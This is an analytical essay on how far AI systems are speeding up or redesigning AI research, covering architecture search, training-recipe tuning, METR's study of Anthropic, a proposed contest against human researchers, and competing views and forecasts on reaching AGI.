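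The tools that Astra wrote for ARC's maze game were a change of the same kind, since its weights stayed the same too.

### Tuning the training recipe

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, let a coding agent work for about two days on the training recipe for a small language model. A training recipe includes how fast the weights change, how large the network is and which data it is trained on. The agent tried about 700 changes, training the model after each one and keeping those that lowered its error on held-out text. About 20 helped. These 20 changes also worked on a larger model, and cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

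Karpathy had already tuned the recipe by hand, so the agent found improvements that an expert had missed. But he had supplied the starting code, the measure of success and the procedure of trying one change after another. Many of the improvements were better settings for parts already in his code.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. An April 2026 study listed in METR's research *Notes* separated people's contributions from agents'. The contest's records are hard to interpret because an agent may have taken its idea from a published paper, and the list omits failed attempts by both people and agents. Good ideas haven't run out as quickly as one might expect. One of the biggest, a new optimiser called Muon (the procedure that decides how much to change each weight), came with the third record, but a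 new form of attention (the part of a network that relates tokens to one another) came with the 58th.

The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark still in preview, covers much larger experiments. It turns real model-development projects into tasks for agents and scores each agent by how far it improves on the human recipe it started from. In the pre-training task, an agent must design a better optimiser for models of six sizes, from 550 million to 2.5 billion weights. Each run is limited to 18,432 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Training the smallest model takes 17.6 hours and the largest takes 2,932, so an agent can run only a few trials at full size and has to judge from smaller models which improvements will hold in larger ones. Other sample tasks involve reinforcement learning and image generation. OpenRSI says the samples may change, so for now the Index is more useful as a test design than as evidence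 about agents.

### Writing faster code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. Language models then propose changes, the evaluator tests them, and the models propose further changes to the best versions.

AlphaEvolve, which uses Gemini models, sped up one piece of the code for training Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a case of AI improving how AI is trained, but the faster code did the same calculations as before, so it didn't change Gemini's architecture or what the model learned.

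The 1% saving is also small compared with the usual rate of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three or four every year. At a factor of three, it falls by 1% in just over three days.

### Designing a new network

Programs have been designing neural networks for a decade. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google trained one network to propose designs for others, rewarding it when a design did well. It tried 12,800 designs on 800 graphics chips. The best one misclassified 3.65% of the small photographs in a standard test, 0.09 percentage points fewer than a comparable human design.

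Zoph and Le had chosen the parts that the program could combine. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random did about as well as several leading search methods that used the same sets of parts, so much of the credit for those methods' results belonged to the people who had chosen the parts.

In 2021, David So and colleagues at Google used a search program to find two simple changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. With 500 million weights, the new version, Primer, needed about a quarter of the computing to reach the same quality as an older transformer design. The program that changed and tested the designs could not hold a conversation or do any other job.

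In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues announced a much more ambitious result in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016 with moves no expert had expected. Their system, ASI-Arch, used language models to propose designs, write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. It ran 1,773 experiments in 20,000 chip-hours and produced 106 designs that the paper called state of the art. All were for linear attention, a form of attention in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

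Critics objected that the title greatly overstated the results. The final tests used models of about 340 million weights, far smaller than commercial ones, and the designs beat the best human ones by only a small margin. The researchers had also chosen the problem, supplied a good starting design and given the system a library of papers on the subject. With 1,773 designs, some will do well by luck. If chance alone put one in twenty ahead of the baseline, about 89 would look like improvements. The researchers retrained the promising designs at a larger size, which removes some of these false improvements but not necessarily all.

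The paper also claimed a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose in a straight line with the computing used. This means the system found new designs at a constant rate for each unit of computing. If it had been getting better at research, the rate should have increased, unless the problems were also getting harder.

Even a good new architecture may contribute less than better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer text reduced the computing needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes, which include architecture and optimiser, reduced it by a factor of 3.7. An AI system that was excellent at choosing training text could therefore speed up progress a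 great deal without redesigning the architecture.

Small experiments can underestimate how much an architecture would help at larger scales. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a modest training run but makes a run 100,000 times as large four times as efficient. Other designs help small models but not large ones.

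### Replacing the learning method

Nearly all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts weights to lower the error. In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google used an evolutionary search to build a learning method from empty programs and basic mathematical operations. The search rediscovered a small neural network trained by gradient descent. This was impressive given how little it started with, but people had known the method for decades.

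In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a system that discovered a rule for reinforcement learning from the results of many game-playing agents using different versions of the rule. The final rule beat the best hand-designed ones across 57 Atari games and did well on games that hadn't been used to find it. However, the researchers supplied the networks, the games and the gradient descent that improved the rule. No published system seems to have replaced the basic method used to train leading language models.

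### What OpenAI's loss record shows

The benchmarks and experiments above are public, but the largest training runs happen inside companies. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, is an unusual record of such runs. It reports the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. Loss, or log-perplexity, is the average error in predicting the next token. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had held out of training.

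According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to produce a run of new results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the loss is the usual average per token, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 40% at a loss of 0.91 and about 47% at 0.76.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the new rate, OpenAI makes a year's worth of its earlier progress in less than two months.

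Neither publication establishes that AI-made discoveries caused this change. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, which would be after the drop in loss. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took part in finding insights about pre-training, but an agent can do that by running experiments that people designed. Cotra and Denain discuss several ways to interpret the change and ask for more data. Their lines show when loss began to fall faster, which isn't enough to identify the cause.

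In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, though it is an outsider's guess. gw points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pre-training. Greg Brockman had described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied those improvements in larger and larger runs, using computing power it had built up in the meantime. This explanation fits the date of the change well and doesn't require AI to have discovered anything.

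OpenAI could make it easier to identify why the loss fell by publishing how much computing each model used. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against computing instead of dates. If the newer models used far more computing, that might explain the drop without any change in methods, but if they used about the same amount, the methods or the data must have improved. More code in the training data could also lower the loss on a sample of code without making the model better at everything else.

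Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, gives two reasons to doubt the measurements. The held-out sample is small, and OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the average error per token can rise even when a model predicts the text equally well. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the early progress would look slower than it was and the later change sharper. Mowshowitz doubts that measurement error explains the whole pattern.

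Pre-training loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss record in December and made the same point about loss. Broader indices of capability don't show the sharp change in OpenAI's loss record. METR hypothesizes in a note that this is because models differ in how well they use many output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

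### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's research

METR has looked more directly for a cause at Anthropic, where its staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

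The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

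In a recent comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a possible explanation for why Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, and Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method a year later. METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist didn't, so its estimate deserves more weight, but readers can't see how it ruled out this explanation.

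Even if METR is right, AI may have helped without designing anything. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because Claude wrote it while the engineer directed and reviewed the work, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks alone in October, double the share in March. Faster coding lets researchers test more of their own ideas, which could speed up progress considerably. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, allows that the acceleration at Anthropic could come from coding help, better research ability or something else.

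Staff surveys are a poor way to test whether an AI system can redesign its own architecture. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and found that an employee survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier work had shown that people find it hard to judge such things. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

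Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress must be at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But the threshold measures speed, so a company could cross it even if people had chosen every experiment and designed every network.

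### Whether self-redesign is a fair criterion

People have general intelligence even though they can't redesign their brains. They can study, take notes and buy better tools, which is more like an AI system editing its own files than designing a new network. An AI system that could do any office job as well as a person but couldn't improve a transformer would still be generally intelligent by most definitions researchers use.

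Success doesn't prove generality either. The search that found Primer improved an architecture but had no abilities outside that task. It is also easy to check whether a small model's loss has fallen, so a system could be very good at lowering it and bad at jobs where success is harder to recognise.

The significance of a successful redesign depends on how much of the research the system did. If people choose the components, the performance measure and the direction of the research, the system may only need to try combinations. A system that starts from a vague goal has to decide which questions matter, design experiments, notice when a result looks wrong and give up on bad ideas. Bennett's artificial scientist needs those abilities, so success from a vague goal would be good evidence that a system met that standard in at least one field.

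A system that redesigns its own network gives no stronger evidence of general intelligence than one that designs a better network for another company's model, because both tasks take the same ability. Self-redesign could make AI far more capable very quickly, since an improved system might be better at finding the next improvement. That would still not show that the system has general intelligence, because a process can have large effects without it.

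### A test against human researchers

A useful test would give an AI system and several teams of experienced researchers the same starting code, training data and computing budget. OpenRSI's 18,432 chip-hours would be a reasonable budget, and the cost of running the AI system should count towards a separate, published limit. The test should also include a simple program that tries random changes. If this program does about as well as the AI system, the people who chose which changes it could try probably deserve most of the credit.

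A contest between AI systems and human experts should last for weeks, because short contests favour the AI systems. In RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that METR released in 2024, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the best agent when both had 32 hours.

Every entrant would have the same task of finding a design that learns more from a given amount of computing. Nobody would suggest ideas to the AI system or help it when it got stuck. The evaluators would test the designs on several kinds of text written after the contest began, and keep that text on separate machines so that no entrant could train on it or read the answers.

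The score could be the computing the old design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the computing the new design needs to reach the same loss. A score of 1.5 would mean that the old design needs 50% more computing. The evaluators would then train each design with 10 and 100 times the most computing that entrants could use for one model. The results might look like these made-up ones.

| Entrant | Largest size in the contest | 10 times the computing | 100 times the computing |
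|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Median human team | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Random changes | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Here the random program found only tricks that help small models, while most of the AI system's gain carried over to larger ones. The system also beat the median human team, but the evaluators would have to check how much the teams' scores varied. If the best team scored 1.6, the system would have done well without surpassing the best people. Repeating each training run with different random starting weights would show how much of a gain was luck.

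Next, the evaluators would undo the changes one at a time. The system had designed a better architecture if restoring the old layers removed nearly all the gain, but had tuned the training settings if restoring the old learning rate did. Independent experts could also search earlier papers for the same idea. An idea taken from a paper may still be useful, and the human teams could use papers too, but only a new idea would be evidence of invention.

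To test for recursive self-improvement, the evaluators would have to train a full-sized successor with the winning design and enter it in another contest with the same budget. The successor would start from the improved design, so the easy gains would be gone. If the old system scored 1.5 and the successor only 1.05, the gains would be dwindling. If the successor scored higher, the evaluators would need to run the old system again from the successor's starting point before crediting the redesign, since the problem might have become easier for both.

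## Judging whether current methods are enough, and what forecasts add

Someone who thinks Astra falls short of general intelligence may still expect a larger model of the same kind to have it. Others think no language model ever will. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls this arguably the central disagreement in forecasting AGI. It divides the disagreement into whether more computing power and data will keep improving AI systems and whether those improvements lead to general intelligence. A system can improve at one task without becoming more general, as chess programs did for decades.

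### More scale and more reinforcement learning

The case for scale starts from a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. A language model's loss falls as a power of C, the computing used to train it:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should give more attention to agents, calls these shrinking gains an inevitable bottleneck. But the formula doesn't predict what a model can do at a given loss. The loss of OpenAI's models had to fall by only about a sixth from GPT-4's level before they began producing new mathematics, though reinforcement learning also helped.

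Believers in scale have made some good predictions. *Position* quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that scaling data, computing and model size could produce an agent able to do many tasks and learn more with little extra data. Today's agents fit that description fairly well. In March 2025, Todd predicted that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses would all keep producing progress through 2028. He checked this prediction in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and all four were still producing progress in October 2026.

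Predictions of when AGI would arrive are harder to check. Barfield, writing for the news agency AFP in March 2025, quoted Dario Amodei of Anthropic as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026". People have been arguing since September about whether it did.

Scaling may also be reaching its limits. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, writes that a Stanford study from November said so. Later that month, OpenAI's record showed its loss falling faster than before. Both could be true if better data and methods caused the faster drop, but OpenAI hasn't published the computing figures that would help show whether they did. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which looks beyond human-level AI, suggests that the central question may be whether money, technology and natural resources can keep growing for long enough.

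### World models learned from perception and action

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded a company, AMI, to pursue a different method. He thinks language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that watching the world teaches a small child more about it than all the text on the internet teaches the largest chatbot. LeCun put numbers on this in 2024. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

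16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

The largest language models of the time had trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, or one-fiftieth as much. This comparison counts bytes rather than useful information, and most of what a child sees is almost identical to what they saw a moment earlier. Children who are born blind also grow up intelligent.

LeCun wants systems to learn a world model that predicts the results of actions. Suppose a robot is about to push a cup. Predicting every pixel of the next camera image would waste effort on flickering light and other details that nobody can predict. In LeCun's design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network compresses the current image into a list of numbers, and a second uses that list and the planned push to predict the compressed version of the next image. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and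 the compressed version of the actual next image, so the system can ignore details that don't help. To plan, the robot tries several pushes in the model and chooses the one with the best predicted result.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) objects that LeCun's design can store facts only in its weights or in a temporary memory. Language models without a harness have the same problem. The method is also at an early stage. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in May gave theoretical support to JEPA's training target but showed that current models were still brittle.

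LeCun's predictions have a mixed record. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that no language model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By early 2023 language models could correctly answer a question about this example, so models could learn more about physical objects from text than he thought.

LeCun has been more accurate about machines that act in the physical world. IT之家's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody had built a car that can drive itself everywhere, or a robot that can do a task without training for it. A teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice. He said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. But "predictable" seems the wrong word for a proof that mathematicians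 had failed to find since 1859, even though the steps of such a proof are easy to check.

Even if LeCun is right about cars and robots, a system could still meet the definitions of AGI that leave out physical skills. The choice between his method and language models may also be less stark than he suggests. *From Tokens to States* (2026), an opinion paper, treats language models as limited world models and describes steps between them and LeCun's JEPA, such as predicting several tokens at once or predicting the network's next internal state. The paper supports LeCun's goal but argues that the hard part is the last step to JEPA, where developers would lose both the internet's supply of training text and an architecture known to work.

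### Symbolic components

For nearly a decade, Gary Marcus has campaigned for AI with symbolic parts, meaning explicit variables, rules and records that a program can manipulate exactly. A network that has learned addition from examples may fail on very long sums, but a program with a rule for carrying works at any length. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra wrote symbolic models of the ARC games. He added that nobody knew how robust this ability was and that he expected Astra to do best in domains where answers can be checked.

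Astra's notes support the claim that symbols are useful more strongly than the claim that engineers have to build symbolic machinery into the system. A person who does algebra on paper also manipulates symbols, but this doesn't show that the rules of algebra are wired into the brain. Astra may have learned to write such notes through ordinary training, but OpenAI hasn't said enough about how Astra works for outsiders to tell.

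Systems whose designers did build in symbolic parts provide better evidence. Case and Danger combined their symbolic program, AlexNot, with the best neural system from the previous year's ARC competition. The combination scored 31.53% on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, and they conclude that the two kinds of method work better together than either does alone. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a March survey, reached a similar conclusion. It also said that leading models did much worse on the newer versions of the test, but within six months this was no longer true of ARC-AGI-3.

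ARC puzzles favour symbolic methods because each has a short, exact rule. *Setting your own homework* (Lampinen, 2026) uses symbolic theories of the mind as a case study in how scientists choose experiments that suit their own theory. The other camps also choose examples that suit their views. People who believe in scale often talk about mathematics, and LeCun often talks about driving.

Marcus made a bad prediction about mathematics. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's recent progress in the subject. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". After OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, Marcus wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI or might only make clever use of Lean and synthetic training data.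 He was right that OpenAI had disclosed too little to tell. But a neural network trained to work with Lean is close to the hybrids he recommends, so by his own theory its success should count at least a little as evidence of generality.

### The claim that neural networks can never be enough

Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, goes further than LeCun or Marcus and argues that AGI cannot emerge from current kinds of neural network at any scale. Bui describes a trained network as a static function that turns inputs into outputs and can't reorganise its own structure. A common reply is that, by the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can imitate any continuous function as closely as desired over a limited range of inputs. Bui answers that the theorem is about the wrong level, because genuine understanding needs the right internal organisation.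 The theorem also guarantees only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them.

"Static function" is a poor description of a network running as an agent, because the harness feeds the model's outputs back to it along with notes and files. The same weights can therefore produce very different behaviour on the hundredth step than on the first. Bui could reply that the weights still haven't changed, but then the disagreement is about whether external memory is good enough, which experiments can test.

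Bui predicts that AGI won't come from these networks but names no task they will fail at and no date. Astra learned the rules of dozens of new games with its weights frozen, but Bui could say that this wasn't genuine understanding. If no behaviour would count as understanding, nothing in 2026 could have counted against the prediction. LeCun's prediction about the table was wrong, but it was more informative because it could be tested.

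### What "current methods" means now

In 2020, scaling meant training a larger network on more text. Leading systems now also have reinforcement learning, long reasoning, search, files for notes, and tools such as Lean, so both sides can credit their own approach when a system succeeds. A believer in scale can say that a neural network found the Riemann proof and used Lean as a person uses a calculator, while Marcus can say that nobody would trust 17 million lines of proof without a symbolic checker.

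One way to tell how much the model and its tools each contribute is to change them separately. There is some evidence of this kind from the ARC games. Astra scored far higher than Sol with much the same memory settings, and Sol's score rose steeply when it used Schema, the harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program. Training and explicit programs can therefore each make a large difference, even on the same test.

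*Position* argues that systems of agents, rather than one ever-larger model, are the likely path to AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) proposes asking which combination of models, tools, institutions and incentives could produce general intelligence, instead of which model is smartest. That question suits anyone judging a product, because customers use the combination.

The success of such systems refutes the view that a larger network alone would do everything. It also counts against the view that language models are a dead end, since a language model still chooses the steps, writes the programs and decides when to use the tools. It best supports the critics who said that language models needed help from other components, although most of that help was ordinary software that a model could learn to use, not a new architecture.

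### What researchers say in surveys

Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reports that 76% called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up" current AI approaches could lead to AGI. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in universities and 19% in companies, according to a forum post by van der Weij. The Decoder adds that 60% expected at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic.

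If the 475 respondents had been chosen at random, the 76% would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The mix of respondents is a bigger worry. Academics can rarely afford to train the largest models, and company researchers make a living from them, so each group has a reason to favour its own kind of work. The question is also vague. Some respondents may not have counted models trained to reason at length, which were only a few months old, as a current approach. Someone could also answer "unlikely" because they think scaling alone will fail, even if they expect scaling plus two modest new ideas to succeed.

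Researchers have misjudged methods before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could choose several, and 47.9% chose cognitive science, 39.6% neural networks, 35.5% large datasets and 32.5% methods that were still completely unknown. Every system discussed here that anyone has since called an AGI was built with neural networks trained on large datasets.

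No later survey seems to have repeated the AAAI question. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes an autumn 2026 survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't show what they think of current methods. A researcher might want a slowdown because current methods are close to AGI, or because even a system well short of it can help criminals break into computers.

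### The shortest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November 2026, mainly because of METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from that estimate that AI multiplies Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. They get this figure by dividing the doubled pace by 1.2, since the pace would still be 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help.

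The update forecasts two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters all think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, and they give it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave the AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

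The forecasters extended the recent trend in AI's research judgment in a straight line and got July or September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The forecasters also took their existing computer model of AI progress, kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027.

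These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most project the same recent acceleration forwards. METR's estimate is also rough and covers only one company. METR would not be surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Even in the most aggressive version of the computer model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up of 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Keeping only the simulations that match that speed-up therefore selects a few unusually fast futures from a model that may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

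The group often revises its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had barely moved and that they felt somewhat more confident. They had begun to rely less on METR's time horizons, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Less than three months later, one report moved all their forecasts. It is sensible to update a forecast on new evidence, but forecasts that one report can move this far should have wide margins of error.

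### Longer forecasts, and what a definition can do to them

Other forecasters expect AGI much later. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares three forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. The AI Futures Project's April forecast was for an automated coder. LEAP, a panel of experts and experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2050 for AGI, which it defined as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

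Different definitions do not explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, and the project gives it a good chance of arriving before 2028. Either the two groups disagree, or the evidence changed between their forecasts. LEAP's members answered in April and May, before Astra and the autumn's results in mathematics. Some people who have seen Astra also doubt the earlier dates. In September, Naam's (2026) *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* set out a sceptic's view of the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself.

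Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could fully take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Similar researchers answered both questions at the same time, so the 69-year difference comes from asking about occupations instead of tasks.

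An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be close together. The researchers probably pictured different things, perhaps a clever program in one case and robot plumbers in the other. Forecasts should therefore be reported with the exact question asked, and even then the date may depend heavily on what respondents imagine when they read it.

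### How past forecasts turned out

Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened and found that almost everyone had expected too little. The table gives some of the forecasts he scored, all for the end of 2026.

| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
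| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd says that someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done well.

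He traces part of his own error to arithmetic. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. A forecaster who expects it to gain two points every six months will predict 12% two years later, while one who expects it to double every six months will predict 64%. No score can keep doubling past 100%, but the second forecaster will usually be closer early in a benchmark's life.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

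Most of the forecasts Todd scored concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI companies have done especially well. The record is different in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger. It had settled five prominent predictions by August, and only the prediction that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four were too optimistic. AI did not make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of that year, or join the workforce in the way Sam Altman had predicted. The site chooses the loudest predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, so its 20% success rate is a harsh measure of forecasters' accuracy.

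*AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly fast, overestimated the pace of measurable progress but underestimated how much the leading company would earn. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

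Forecasters have therefore tended to underestimate how soon AI would solve problems with checkable answers and overestimate how soon it would affect jobs. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This record is a reason to doubt claims that AI will never solve a certain kind of mathematical problem, or that it will replace a profession next year.

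### What a forecast says about today's systems

Forecasts of AGI are poor evidence of how intelligent Astra is now, because they mix evidence about current systems with guesses about future spending, discoveries and political decisions. If governments agreed tomorrow to a long pause in AI development, forecasts would move by years without any change in Astra's intelligence. The AI Futures Project's dates do imply that no current system meets its milestones, but that judgment comes from tests and from evidence inside companies, much of which readers can examine directly.

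Failed forecasts can be more informative about current systems, provided the forecaster gave a reason. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought language models might be the wrong tool for predicting world events because they seemed poor at finding new ideas at the edge of human knowledge. He withdrew that reason in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) after language models solved important open problems in mathematics. By then, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament.

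Todd also based his 7% on the stated assumption that there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. A single surprise doesn't prove 7% was a bad estimate, since events with that probability should happen about one time in 14. But hundreds of solved problems are hard to reconcile with a large gap, at least in mathematics. Evaluators can test current systems to see whether such a gap remains in medicine, business or law.
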